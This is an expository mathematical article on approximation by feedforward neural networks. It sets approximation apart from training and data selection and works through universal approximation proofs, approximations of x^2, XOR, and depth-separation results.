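# Approximation by deep feedforward networks: what the question asks, and how it differs from training and from choosing data

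## Three questions about a network and a function

A feedforward neural network is a function built from simple steps, each with numbers that can be adjusted to change the function. People use networks mostly to approximate some other function, called the *target function*, $f$. For example, $f$ might map a photograph to the name of the object in it, or the settings of a physical simulation to its result.

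A network can fail to approximate $f$ for three different reasons. There may be no setting of its adjustable numbers that brings it close to $f$. A good setting may exist, but training, the procedure that adjusts the numbers, doesn't find it. Or the observations of $f$ used in training may not determine $f$, so a network can match all of them and still be badly wrong in between. Approximation theory deals only with whether a good setting exists, so its theorems are not predictions about trained networks. Mathematicians have worked on this question since about 1960, and Gühring, Raslan and Kutyniok (2020), in *Expressivity of Deep Neural Networks*, consider it relatively well understood compared with the rest of deep learning.

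### The network, layer by layer

DeVore, Hanin and Petrova (2020), in *Neural Network Approximation*, define a network by a recursion. With a slight change of letters, for an input $x$ with $d$ coordinates and a single number as output, it is

$$X^{(0)}=x,\qquad X^{(\ell)}=\sigma\big(A^{(\ell)}X^{(\ell-1)}+b^{(\ell)}\big)\ \text{ for }\ell=1,\dots,L,\qquad g(x)=A^{(L+1)}X^{(L)}+b^{(L+1)}.$$

Each hidden layer multiplies the vector from the previous layer by a matrix of *weights* $A^{(\ell)}$, adds a vector of *biases* $b^{(\ell)}$, and applies a fixed *activation function* $\sigma$ to every coordinate. The output layer does the same without the activation. The most common choice of $\sigma$ is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)=\max\{0,t\}$.

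The activation $\sigma$ keeps the layers from collapsing into one. Zhao (2026) writes out the calculation in *From Approximation to Emergence*. Without $\sigma$, two layers give $A^{(2)}(A^{(1)}x+b^{(1)})+b^{(2)}$, which is again a matrix times $x$ plus a constant vector, and the same happens with twenty layers. With ReLU, the output is continuous and piecewise linear, so for a single input variable its graph is a chain of straight segments.

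The *width* $W$ is the number of coordinates, or units, in a hidden layer, and the *depth* $L$ is the number of hidden layers. (If the layers differ in size, one can pad the narrow ones with zeros.) Counting the entries of all the matrices and vectors gives the number of parameters,

$$n=(d+1)W+W(W+1)(L-1)+(W+1).$$

With one input variable and one hidden layer of ten units, $n$ is 31. A second hidden layer of the same width adds 110. Papers define depth differently, which causes confusion. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Zhao, Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts weight matrices, so a network with one hidden layer has depth two there and depth one in the formula above.

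Here $\theta$ denotes the list of all $n$ parameters, and $g_\theta$ denotes the resulting function. The *network class* is the set of all $g_\theta$ for one architecture. Gühring and colleagues distinguish strictly between the list and the function. The distinction matters because training adjusts the parameters, but approximation depends only on the function, and different lists can give the same function. In a ReLU network, for example, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged. The network class is also not a linear space, since the sum of two of its members may fall outside it. Finding the member closest to $f$ is therefore not a linear-algebra problem, whereas it would be one for polynomials of a fixed degree under mean-square error.

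### Measuring the distance to the target

"Close to $f$" needs a definition, and two are in common use. The *uniform error* is the largest gap over all inputs in the domain, and the *mean-square error* is the average squared gap under a stated distribution $P$ of inputs:

$$\|f-g\|_\infty=\max_x|f(x)-g(x)|,\qquad \mathbb E_{x\sim P}\,\big(f(x)-g(x)\big)^2 .$$

The function $f(x)=x^2$ on $[0,1]$, which will be the running example, shows the difference. A network with a single ReLU unit, weights equal to 1 and biases equal to 0, has output $x$ on this interval. Its uniform error is $1/4$, at $x=1/2$. Its mean-square error is $1/30$ if the inputs are spread evenly over $[0,1]$, but about 0.003 if they are spread evenly over $[0,\,0.1]$. The uniform error over $[0,1]$ does not depend on how the inputs are distributed.

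The main argument for using the uniform error is that it doesn't depend on the distribution of future inputs, which is usually unknown. Poggio, Banburski and Liao (2019), in *Theoretical Issues in Deep Networks*, adopt it so that their results hold for any distribution. Gühring and colleagues add an inequality that links uniform error to expected loss. If the loss, the penalty for a wrong prediction, changes by at most $\Lambda$ per unit change in the prediction, then a network within uniform error $\varepsilon$ of the ideal predictor has an expected loss at most $\Lambda\varepsilon$ above the ideal predictor's, under any distribution.

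The mean-square error is closer to what a statistician measures on test data. E, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning*, call it the population risk and aim to minimize it. It never exceeds the square of the uniform error, but a small mean-square error does not guarantee a small uniform error. Zhao warns that a function with small average error may behave poorly on regions of negligible probability. A theorem about one measure therefore does not automatically carry over to the other.

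Most theorems cover a whole *target class* of functions, such as all functions on $[0,1]$ whose second derivative stays within a fixed bound. The class represents what one knows about $f$ in advance.

### The questions

The approximation question is whether some setting of the weights comes close to $f$. In symbols, how small is

$$\inf_\theta\|f-g_\theta\|\,?$$

This number is the *approximation error*. The infimum is over all lists of parameters. In the one-unit example above, lowering the output bias from 0 to $-1/8$ cuts the uniform error from $1/4$ to $1/8$, and other parameters may reduce it further. For a target class, the approximation error is the worst case over its members. The choice of $\theta$ may use full knowledge of $f$ at every input, and the effort of finding $\theta$ is not counted.

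The training question begins with $N$ fixed pairs $(x_i,y_i)$, where $y_i=f(x_i)$, possibly with noise. A training procedure tries to reduce the loss on these pairs,

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big(g_\theta(x_i)-y_i\big)^2 ,$$

usually by gradient descent: start from random parameters and take repeated small steps in the direction in which $\mathcal L$ falls fastest. Does this reach a good setting? The phrase hides an ambiguity. Training can bring the loss to zero and still miss $f$ between the data points, and in that case the descent has done its job. So it is cleaner to put the question in two parts. Does the procedure bring the loss near the smallest value that the network class allows? And if many settings attain that value, at which of them does it stop? DeVore and colleagues point out that when $n$ exceeds $N$, as it usually does in practice, there are generally infinitely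 many settings that fit the data exactly.

Much theory ignores all this. Suh and Cheng (2024) note in *A Survey on Statistical Theory of Deep Learning* that the statistical results that build on approximation theory assume the best fit to the data can be found, and they call this a strong assumption.

The data question is which inputs to observe, and how many. It takes as given a budget of $N$ observations and a target class $K$. Krieg and Ullrich (2026), in *Approximation of Functions*, state it as the size of

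$$\inf_{x_1,\dots,x_N,\;\Phi}\ \sup_{f\in K}\ \big\|f-\Phi\big(f(x_1),\dots,f(x_N)\big)\big\| .$$

Here $\Phi$ is any rule that turns $N$ numbers into a function. We choose the points and the rule together, then measure the error for the worst $f$ in the class. Training a network is one possible $\Phi$, so a lower bound on this quantity holds for every network and every way of training it.

The question is much older than deep learning and has a different name in almost every field. *Optimal sampling for least-squares approximation* (Adcock, 2024) lists several: optimal design of experiments in statistics, active learning in machine learning, sensor placement in signal processing, and optimal information in information-based complexity, the theory of how much data a numerical problem requires. *Optimal experimental design* (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024) surveys the statistical version,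 where the *design* is whatever the experimenter controls, which in a regression problem is the inputs at which to observe. The experimenter needs a model or a target class because they have to judge a design before its data exist.

### Full access, supplied data and queries

The three questions differ most in what one may know about $f$. DeVore and colleagues assume full access to $f$ for nearly all of their survey. They distinguish this from two more realistic situations, in which one either receives some data observations of $f$ or may query $f$ to gain information. They do so because one might be able to approximate $f$ well with full access but not with the limited information available.

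It helps to think of a method as a map from what one knows to a list of parameters. Under full access the parameters may depend on the whole of $f$. With supplied data they may depend on $f$ only through the $N$ pairs, wherever those happen to lie. With queries they still depend only on $N$ pairs, but the choice of the inputs is now part of the method. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, draws the same contrast between training passively on a fixed dataset and choosing what to ask for next. (A method with queries may fix all its inputs at the start or choose each one after seeing the earlier answers, and these are not equally powerful in general.)

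We have full access to $x^2$. We don't have it for the map from a photograph's pixels to a name, since nobody can write that map down, and the labelled pictures are whatever someone has collected. A simulation lies between these cases because we can compute $f$ at any input we choose, but only with substantial work. *Learning smooth functions in high dimensions* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and colleagues, 2024) describes target functions of this sort, where each value requires either a computationally demanding numerical solution of a differential equation or a physical experiment. It argues that theorems on the existence of good networks are little help in predicting what happens when we compute a network from such data.

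DeVore and colleagues also observe that data alone guarantee nothing about $f$ at new inputs. For example, $x^2$ and $x^2+100\sin(2\pi x)$ agree at $0$, $1/2$ and $1$. Only an assumption about $f$, that is, a target class, can rule out the second function. They add that guarantees from data must be worse than guarantees under full access to $f$. It would be safer to say "no better", which holds because anyone with full access could use only the data.

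### The commoner division

Most writers on deep learning theory divide it into approximation, optimization and generalization, as Poggio and colleagues do in their title. Zhao explains these as three events that must all occur before a trained network is useful: the network class contains a good predictor, training finds parameters that do well on the data, and the resulting function keeps doing well on new inputs. Approximation means the same thing in this division as in the earlier one, and optimization is close to the training question. The two divisions differ mainly in generalization.

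Other sources divide the subject differently. Jiao and colleagues bound the total error by a sum of approximation, statistical and optimization error. Suh and Cheng divide the subject into approximation, training dynamics and generative models, and *TASI Lectures on Physics for Machine Learning* (2024) divides it into expressivity, statistics and dynamics. E and colleagues divide it by ingredient, into the network class, the loss function and the training algorithm. They place generalization under both the network class, where it means the gap between training and test error, and the training algorithm, where it means whether the algorithm's solutions do well on test data.

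That double entry seems right, because generalization depends on more than one ingredient. The Runge phenomenon, an example that E and colleagues use, shows this without a network. A high-degree polynomial that interpolates $1/(1+25x^2)$ on an evenly spaced grid over $[-1,1]$ has zero error at the grid points but very large error between them near the ends. One well-known fix is to keep the grid and fit a polynomial of much lower degree by least squares, which changes the fitting rule. Another is to keep the degree and the number of points but crowd the points towards the ends of the interval, which changes the data. Both improve generalization, but only the second is data selection, and it is available only to someone who can choose the points.

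The triad has no separate place for this last possibility. The theory usually starts from a sample drawn from an unknown distribution. That is reasonable for photographs, but it fits badly when each observation requires a simulation and the researcher chooses which simulations to run. *A multi-fidelity neural network surrogate sampling method for uncertainty quantification* (2019), a paper on replacing such simulations with networks, lists as an open question how the quality of the approximation depends on the chosen data points when the network structure is fixed. Results on expressive power do not address this question.

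Separating the questions of approximation, training and data selection has a weakness when the data come from outside and many networks fit them perfectly. The quality of the prediction then depends on both the training procedure and the data, so neither the training question nor the data question covers this case by itself.

### The questions for $x^2$

The graph of a ReLU network in one variable consists of straight segments, so no such network equals $x^2$ on $[0,1]$, and the approximation error is positive for every $n$. How fast does the error fall as $n$ grows, and does it matter whether the extra parameters go into width or depth?

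In the training question, the data are fixed as twenty evenly spaced inputs and their squares, and the network has one hidden layer of ten units, with 31 parameters in total. Does gradient descent from a random start bring the loss near its minimum, and how does the trained network's uniform error compare with the smallest that any choice of those 31 parameters can achieve?

The data question needs a class of possible functions, because an experimenter who already knows that $f$ is $x^2$ learns nothing by observing it. Suppose the experimenter knows only that the second derivative of $f$ lies between $-2$ and $2$. The question is then where to observe $f$, and how many observations are needed before a rule for estimating $f$ from them can guarantee a uniform error below 0.001 for every function in the class, including $x^2$.

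## What an approximation theorem states

The best-known results about networks as approximators are the *universal approximation theorems*. Their target class is the set of all continuous functions on a bounded domain, such as the cube $[0,1]^d$, and most of them concern networks with one hidden layer:

$$g_\theta(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{W}a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x+b_j).$$

Here $w_j\cdot x$ is the weighted sum of the $d$ input coordinates that enters unit $j$, $b_j$ is the unit's bias and $a_j$ its output weight. (There is no output bias, but a unit with zero input weights has a constant output and can take its place.) For ReLU and almost every other activation, the following holds:

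*For every continuous $f$ on $[0,1]^d$ and every $\varepsilon>0$, there exist a width $W$ and parameters $\theta$ such that $|f(x)-g_\theta(x)|\le\varepsilon$ for all $x$ in $[0,1]^d$.*

### The order of the quantifiers

The width comes after $f$ and $\varepsilon$ in this sentence, so it may depend on both. In *Negative results for approximation using single layer and multilayer feedforward neural networks*, Almira, Lopez-de-Teruel and colleagues (2018) explicitly write the required number of units as a function of the accuracy, the target and the activation.

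If we reverse the order and ask for one width that works for every $f$, the statement is false for ReLU. With one input variable, $W$ ReLU units give a graph of at most $W+1$ straight segments. Suppose the target runs back and forth between 0 and 1, making $W+2$ runs in all. A network with uniform error below $1/2$ would have to cross $1/2$ during each run. Each segment can cross it at most once, so the network would need at least $W+2$ segments.

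The reversed statement can be true for contrived activations. Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993) remark in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function* that, for a suitable continuous $\sigma$, a single unit is enough to approximate all functions of one variable. Roughly, one can list countably many functions, some of which come arbitrarily close to any given continuous function, and lay their graphs end to end along the graph of $\sigma$. The unit's weight and bias then select the stretch that approximates the target function. Nobody would use such an activation, but it shows that the number of units is a poor measure of a network's complexity unless one also restricts $\sigma$.

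The theorem states only that an approximating network exists. It involves no data points, algorithm or running time. The early papers were clear about these limits. Leshno and colleagues write that their paper "does not concern learning", and Cybenko (1989) notes in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* that the theorem puts no limit on the number of units or the size of the weights. Later descriptions are sometimes looser. Almira and colleagues, for example, paraphrase the theorem as meaning that one can "in principle" train a network to approximate $f$.

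The bounded domain also matters. A finite sum of bounded units is bounded, so no network with a bounded activation stays close to $x^2$ on the whole real line.

### Representation, interpolation, density and rates

People easily confuse universality with some neighbouring statements, which Hutter, in *Introduction to Neural Network Approximation Theory*, separates.

*Exact representation* means that some network equals $f$ everywhere. Cybenko considers this too much to ask, and we have already seen that no ReLU network equals $x^2$ on $[0,1]$. There is a famous exact theorem, due to Kolmogorov in 1957, which looks a lot like a statement about networks. It writes every continuous $f$ on the cube as

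$$f(x)=\sum_{q=1}^{2d+1}\psi_q\Big(\sum_{p=1}^{d}\varphi_{q,p}(x_p)\Big)$$

with continuous functions $\psi_q$ and $\varphi_{q,p}$ of one variable. However, the outer functions $\psi_q$ change with $f$, whereas a network has one activation for all targets. For this reason Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, deny that Kolmogorov's theorem can explain what networks achieve in applications.

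*Interpolation* means that some network takes prescribed values at finitely many points. For any continuous activation that isn't a polynomial, $N$ units suffice for $N$ points. Of these statements, only this one involves data points, and it doesn't constrain the network anywhere else. For example, a step unit outputs 0 when its input is negative and 1 otherwise. Three step units that jump from 0 to 1 at $x = 0$, $1/2$ and $1$ can match $x^2$ at those points, but the network's output is $1/4$ everywhere between $1/2$ and $1$, so its error approaches $3/4$ as $x$ approaches 1 from below.

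The universal theorem establishes *density*: networks of some width come within any $\varepsilon$ of $f$ over the whole domain. It doesn't give a *rate*, which is a bound on how quickly the error falls as the network grows. Almira and colleagues prove that there is no such bound for continuous functions in general. For $d\ge 2$, any continuous activation, and any sequence $\varepsilon_1,\varepsilon_2,\dots$ that tends to zero, however slowly, there is a continuous $f$ whose approximation error with $W$ units is at least $\varepsilon_W$ for every $W$. For instance, if $\varepsilon_W=1/\log_{10}W$ from $W=10$ onwards, approximating that $f$ to an error of 0.01 requires at least $10^{100}$ units. For ReLU, they also prove similar results in one variable and for networks with many layers. Getting a rate requires assuming more about $f$ than continuity.

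### A proof with step units

The simplest universal theorem does make such an assumption. Suppose that $f$ on $[0,1]$ has *Lipschitz constant* $C$, meaning that $|f(x)-f(y)|\le C|x-y|$ for all $x$ and $y$. Then some network with $C/\varepsilon$ step units, rounded up, approximates $f$ with uniform error at most $\varepsilon$. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (Mukherjee and Talukdar, 2026) gives a short proof.

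Let $W$ be $C/\varepsilon$ rounded up, let $H$ be the step function, with $H(t)=1$ for $t\ge0$ and $H(t)=0$ otherwise, and put $t_j=j/W$ for $j=0,\dots,W-1$. Define

$$g(x)=f(t_0)\,H(x-t_0)+\sum_{j=1}^{W-1}\big(f(t_j)-f(t_{j-1})\big)\,H(x-t_j).$$

For a given $x$, let $t_\ell$ be the last of these points that is not to the right of $x$. The units up to $\ell$ are on and the others are off. The sum telescopes, which leaves $g(x)=f(t_\ell)$. Since $x$ is at most $1/W$ away from $t_\ell$,

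$$|f(x)-g(x)|=|f(x)-f(t_\ell)|\le C\,|x-t_\ell|\le \frac{C}{W}\le\varepsilon .$$

The function $x^2$ has Lipschitz constant 2 on $[0,1]$, because $|x^2-y^2|=(x+y)|x-y|$ and $x+y\le2$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$ the theorem gives $2/0.01=200$ units, with jumps 0.005 apart. The output weight of unit $j$ is $(2j-1)/40000$ for $j\ge1$. The error is largest at $x=1$, where the network outputs $0.995^2=0.990025$ instead of 1, a difference of 0.009975. Near $x=0$ the jumps are much closer together than an error of 0.01 requires.

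The number 200 is only an upper bound. If each step had the height of $f$ at the middle of its interval instead of the left end, the error would halve, so 100 units would be enough. That number can't be much lower for the whole target class. The function $2x$ also has Lipschitz constant 2, and its values fill the interval from 0 to 2. A constant piece can be within 0.01 of values spanning at most 0.02, so any staircase within 0.01 of $2x$ needs at least 100 pieces.

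This proof is unusually informative because it gives the width and every weight. The weights depend on $f$ at only 200 points, although that number is not part of the theorem. The result is still not about training. A step function has derivative zero everywhere except at its jump, so the gradient provides no information about where to move the jumps.

### Cybenko's proof

Cybenko's theorem covers any number of input variables and any continuous *sigmoidal* activation, meaning one that tends to 0 at $-\infty$ and to 1 at $+\infty$. Cybenko proves it by contradiction.

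Let $S$ be the set of all networks with one hidden layer, of any width. The sum of two such networks is a wider network, so $S$ is a linear space, unlike the set of networks of one fixed width. If $S$ is not dense, the functions that these networks can approximate arbitrarily well form a proper closed linear subspace of the space of continuous functions on the cube.

A plane through the origin in three-dimensional space has a nonzero vector perpendicular to everything in it. The Hahn–Banach theorem gives the analogue for functions: there is a continuous linear map $T$ from continuous functions to numbers that is zero on all of $S$ but not zero everywhere. By the Riesz representation theorem, $T$ is integration against a finite signed measure $\mu$, which one can picture as positive and negative mass spread over the cube. Since each single unit belongs to $S$,

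$$\int_{[0,1]^d}\sigma(w\cdot x+b)\,d\mu(x)=0\qquad\text{for all }w\text{ and }b.$$

So $\mu$ annihilates every unit. It remains to show that $\mu$ must be zero, which would contradict the choice of $T$.

Cybenko now makes the units steeper. The function $\sigma(\lambda(w\cdot x+b)+c)$ is also a unit, with weights $\lambda w$ and bias $\lambda b+c$. As $\lambda$ grows, it tends to 1 on the open half-space where $w\cdot x+b>0$ and to 0 where $w\cdot x+b<0$. On the boundary plane between them it equals $\sigma(c)$ throughout. The integrals converge too, because $\sigma$ is bounded, so

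$$\mu(\text{open half-space})+\sigma(c)\,\mu(\text{boundary plane})=0\qquad\text{for every }c.$$

Letting $c$ go to $-\infty$ removes the second term, so the open half-space has measure zero. Letting $c$ go to $+\infty$ shows that the closed half-space also has measure zero.

If $\mu$ had only positive mass, we would be finished, since some half-space contains the whole cube. With a signed measure, positive and negative mass could still cancel in every half-space. To exclude this, fix $w$. The slab of points where $w\cdot x$ lies in a given interval is the difference of two half-spaces, so it has measure zero. Therefore $\int h(w\cdot x)\,d\mu=0$ for every function $h$ that is constant on each of finitely many intervals. On the cube, $w\cdot x$ takes values only in a bounded range, and over a bounded range such step functions approximate the sine and cosine uniformly. This gives

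$$\int_{[0,1]^d}e^{i\,w\cdot x}\,d\mu(x)=0\qquad\text{for every }w.$$

The left-hand side is the Fourier transform of $\mu$, and a finite measure whose Fourier transform vanishes is zero. That is the contradiction.

(Both Cybenko and Mukherjee and Talukdar justify the last step by claiming that finite sums of interval steps can approximate every bounded measurable function on the line. That is false even for the sine, which oscillates forever. The bounded range of $w\cdot x$ repairs the argument.)

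Textbooks still use this proof, and *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) presents it in Cybenko's two parts. An activation is *discriminatory* if the zero measure is the only measure against which all its units integrate to zero. The first part shows that discriminatory activations give density, and the second shows that continuous sigmoidal functions are discriminatory. The proof does not give the width or weights needed to approximate a particular function, even $x^2$. Cybenko acknowledges this and strongly suspects that most approximation problems will need "astronomical numbers of terms".

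Classification needs a separate result because the target function jumps from one label to another. A continuous network has a uniform error of at least half the jump, whatever its width. Cybenko proves instead that some network is within $\varepsilon$ of the target except on a set of volume at most $\varepsilon$. The result doesn't locate that set, but for a single closed region, Cybenko shows that some network misclassifies only points in a thin band just outside the region.

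### Which activations work

Leshno and colleagues proved that networks with one hidden layer and a locally bounded, piecewise continuous activation $\sigma$ are universal, meaning dense in the continuous functions, if and only if $\sigma$ is not a polynomial.

It is easy to see why a polynomial fails. If $\sigma$ has degree $k$, then $\sigma(w\cdot x+b)$ is a polynomial in $x$ of degree at most $k$, and so is any sum of such units. Extra width doesn't raise the degree. With $\sigma(t)=t^2$ and one input variable, every network is a quadratic, and the best quadratic approximation to $x^3$ on $[0,1]$ has uniform error $1/32$. The error stays there with a million units. Meanwhile a single unit of this kind represents $x^2$ exactly, so a network class can be perfect for one target function without being universal. (More layers do raise the degree, but only to $k^L$, so a fixed depth doesn't help.)

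The other direction takes more work. If $\sigma$ is smooth, the combination

$$\frac{\sigma(b+hx)-2\sigma(b)+\sigma(b-hx)}{h^2}$$

is a network with three units, and as $h$ shrinks it tends to $\sigma''(b)\,x^2$. Higher differences give $\sigma^{(k)}(b)\,x^k$ in the same way. For each $k$ there is some $b$ at which the $k$-th derivative is nonzero, since otherwise $\sigma$ would be a polynomial. Networks can therefore approximate every power of $x$, hence every polynomial, and by Weierstrass's theorem polynomials approximate every continuous function on an interval. For activations with corners or jumps, Leshno and colleagues first smooth $\sigma$ by averaging it over small shifts, which a sum of shifted units can imitate. They get from one variable to $d$ by approximating $f$ with sums of functions that each depend on a single combination $w\cdot x$.

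With $\sigma(t)=e^t$, $b=0$ and $h=0.1$, the network $100e^{0.1x}-200+100e^{-0.1x}$ is within 0.00084 of $x^2$ on $[0,1]$. It uses three units, while the staircase needed 200 for an error of 0.01. Smaller $h$ makes the error as small as we like with the same three units, but the output weights grow like $1/h^2$. The approximation error of this network class for $x^2$ is therefore zero, although no member of the class equals $x^2$. If a theorem doesn't limit the weights, the small error it guarantees for a few units can require very large weights.

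The biases are also needed. Without them, every network with $\sigma(t)=\sin t$ outputs zero at $x=0$, so its uniform error in approximating $\cos x$ on $[-1,1]$ is at least 1.

### A threshold unit and XOR

Universality lets the width grow. At a fixed size, approximation can fail outright, and the classic example is the function XOR. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Consider a single threshold unit with output $H(w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b)$. To compute XOR it would have to satisfy four conditions:

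$$b<0,\qquad w_1+b\ge0,\qquad w_2+b\ge0,\qquad w_1+w_2+b<0 .$$

Adding the two middle conditions gives $w_1+w_2+2b\ge0$, so $w_1+w_2+b\ge-b>0$, which contradicts the last one. Geometrically, no straight line separates the points $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ from $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$.

Neither the data nor the training causes this failure. The four input–output pairs are the whole target function, so more data could not help, and even a perfect search over $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ would find no suitable values. When a network trains badly in practice, we rarely have a proof that no good $\theta$ exists, and the poor result alone doesn't show whether one does.

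The remedy is to change the network class. Two threshold units in a hidden layer compute XOR exactly, as $H(x_1+x_2-\tfrac12)-H(x_1+x_2-\tfrac32)$. A single unit with a different activation also computes it exactly. Hutter mentions $\sin^2$, and $\sin^2\!\big(\tfrac{\pi}{2}(x_1+x_2)\big)$ equals 0, 1 and 0 when the inputs sum to 0, 1 and 2.

### Universality and the success of networks

In the late 1980s, networks were doing well in many applications. Hornik and colleagues concluded from their universality theorem that these successes reflected the general approximation power of networks and were "not just flukes". They also concluded that any failure must come from inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or a target that isn't a deterministic function of the input.

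The conclusion about failures is nearly right, but it omits failures caused by data that don't determine the target, unless one counts those as inadequate learning. The conclusion about successes is much weaker, though many people still draw it. DeVore and colleagues object that polynomials, splines and wavelets are also universal, so universality can't be the main reason networks work so well. The staircase from the earlier proof is also universal for continuous functions on $[0,1]$, and it is little more than a table of 200 values.

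Universality also does not guarantee that a given method will find a good approximation. By Weierstrass's theorem, polynomials can approximate the function in Runge's example as closely as we like, but polynomial interpolation at evenly spaced points does not converge to it.

Success does not require universality, because a network only needs to approximate the target at hand, as networks with the quadratic activation do for $x^2$. Hutter states that one must be able to approximate a function to learn it. Hutter also suggests that a network can learn exactly the functions it can approximate when the training algorithm finds the global minimum. This seems wrong if the minimum is of the loss on finitely many data points. The three step units above have zero loss on their three points but miss $x^2$ by almost $3/4$ elsewhere.

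Universality establishes that a large enough network faces no obstacle of the XOR kind. An explanation of why networks succeed has to use something that distinguishes them from polynomials and splines. The difference might lie in how training chooses among the many networks that fit the data, or in how much data networks need. It might also lie within approximation theory, if networks reach a given accuracy with fewer parameters on the functions that matter in practice. Density theorems can't show whether they do, because they don't bound the size of the network.

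## What counts as the size of a network

To bring the size of the network into the question, fix a target class $K$ and an architecture with $n$ parameters, and ask how fast

$$E_n(K)=\sup_{f\in K}\ \inf_{\theta\in\mathbb R^n}\ \|f-g_\theta\|$$

falls as $n$ grows. This is the worst-case approximation error from before, now with the size made explicit. All functions in $K$ share the architecture, so only the parameters vary with $f$. If $E_n(K)$ shrinks like $n^{-a}$, the exponent $a$ is the *approximation rate*, and an error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $\varepsilon^{-1/a}$ parameters. At rate 2, ten times as many parameters make the error a hundred times smaller. At rate 1/50, merely halving the error takes $2^{50}$ times as many.

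An *upper bound* on $E_n(K)$ comes from a construction that gives, for each $f$ in $K$, parameters $\theta$ whose network approximates $f$ with small error. A *lower bound* requires a proof that, for at least one $f$ in $K$, no choice of $\theta$ gives an error below the bound. Such proofs usually count something that $n$ parameters limit, such as the number of straight segments in the graph of the function the network computes.

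Both bounds are easy to prove for $x^2$ on $[0,1]$ and one hidden layer of $W$ ReLU units. The network's graph has at most $W+1$ straight segments, so one of them spans an interval of length at least $1/(W+1)$. On an interval of length $h$, the best straight-line approximation to $x^2$ has maximum error $h^2/8$. Every such network therefore has uniform error at least $1/(8(W+1)^2)$. For the upper bound, join $W+1$ evenly spaced points of the parabola by chords, and lower the whole chain by half of its largest gap. A network with $W$ units and an output bias can produce this chain, which has error $1/(8W^2)$. For the network with ten units and 31 parameters, the approximation error is between 0.00103 and 0.00125. Since $n=3W+1$, the error is of order $n^{-2}$, so the rate is 2.

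### Squaring by repeated folding

Depth does far better than this, by a construction that Yarotsky (2016) gives in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*. It starts from the *tent map*

$$s(x)=\begin{cases}2x,&0\le x\le \tfrac12\\ 2(1-x),&\tfrac12\le x\le 1\end{cases}\;=\;2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12),$$

which folds the interval in half and stretches it back to full length. Let $s_k$ be the tent map applied $k$ times. As $x$ runs from 0 to 1, $s(x)$ covers the interval once forwards and once backwards, so each further application doubles the number of teeth. The sawtooth $s_k$ has $2^{k-1}$ teeth, and each doubling costs only one more layer of two units.

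Now let $p_m$ be the chain of chords that meets the parabola at the multiples of $2^{-m}$. Going from $p_{m-1}$ to $p_m$ adds a point in the middle of each chord. The old chord has length $h=2^{-(m-1)}$ along the $x$-axis and passes $h^2/4=4^{-m}$ above the parabola at its midpoint. So $p_{m-1}-p_m$ is zero at the old points, $4^{-m}$ at the new ones, and straight in between, which makes it equal to $s_m/4^m$. Starting from $p_0(x)=x$ and adding up the corrections gives

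$$p_m(x)=x-\sum_{k=1}^m\frac{s_k(x)}{4^k},\qquad \max_{0\le x\le1}|p_m(x)-x^2|=2^{-(2m+2)} .$$

For instance, at $x=1/4$, $s_1=1/2$, $s_2=1$ and all later terms are zero, so the sum is $1/4-1/8-1/16=1/16$, which equals $x^2$. Five compositions give an error of $1/4096$, about 0.00024.

Jiao and colleagues write out this network with a width of at most five, but three units per layer are enough: two compute the next sawtooth, and the third carries the running total $p_k$, which ReLU passes on unchanged because it is never negative. With this width, the formula for $n$ gives $12m-2$ parameters. For $m=5$ that is 58, whereas one hidden layer needs at least 67 for the same error, so depth reduces the count only slightly. For $m=10$ the error is $2.4\times10^{-7}$, and the deep network has 118 parameters, whereas one hidden layer needs at least 2,173. Each additional layer adds 12 parameters and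 divides the error by four, so $n$ grows only like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

Networks of fixed depth cannot achieve this. Yarotsky proves that with $L$ hidden layers, approximating any non-affine function with continuous second derivatives takes at least $c\,\varepsilon^{-1/(2L)}$ units, where $c$ depends on the function and on $L$. This is again because the number of segments grows only like a fixed power of the number of units when $L$ is fixed. The squaring network also yields products, through $xy=\frac12\big((x+y)^2-x^2-y^2\big)$, and hence polynomials in several variables.

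### How much depth can save

The sawtooth itself is an even better target for showing the benefit of depth. Telgarsky (2016) proves in *Benefits of depth in neural networks* that for every $k$ there is a ReLU network with $2k^3+8$ layers and $3k^3+12$ units that differs by at least $1/64$, on average over the cube, from every network with at most $k$ layers and $2^k$ units. The theorem also covers shallow networks with maximum or piecewise polynomial units. Zhao states a version in one variable, where the deep network has on the order of $L^2$ layers, the shallow one has $L$, and the gap is at least $1/32$.

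Adding units adds bends to a graph, while composing layers multiplies them. In a ReLU network of one variable, a hidden layer of $w$ units splits each existing segment into at most $w+1$, since each unit can add at most one bend to it. A network with $L$ hidden layers and $U$ units in total therefore has at most $(1+U/L)^L$ segments. The target $s_m$ has $2^{m-1}$ teeth, so a network with at most $2^{m-2}$ segments is a straight line on at least half of them. The straight line closest to a tooth on average is the constant $1/2$, with an average gap of $1/4$, so the average gap over $[0,1]$ is at least $1/8$.

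For $m=102$, the deep network has 102 layers of two units each, or 204 units in total. A network with ten hidden layers needs more than 10,230 units to get the average gap below $1/8$, and a network with one hidden layer needs about $10^{30}$.

These numbers are for an unusual target function. *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015) notes that the slope of $s_k$ is exactly $2^k$. For $s_{102}$, a change in the 31st decimal place of the input can swing the output from 0 to 1. Such functions are also rare. Telgarsky shows that for any given network, however deep, if we label enough points 0 or 1 at random, then with high probability every setting of the network's parameters gets at least a quarter of the labels wrong.

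The function doesn't have to be extremely steep, though. *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2015) proves an exponential separation between networks that differ by a single layer, using functions of $d$ variables whose Lipschitz constant grows only polynomially in $d$. Depth also reduces the size needed to approximate $x^2$, a very simple curved function, but only at high accuracy.

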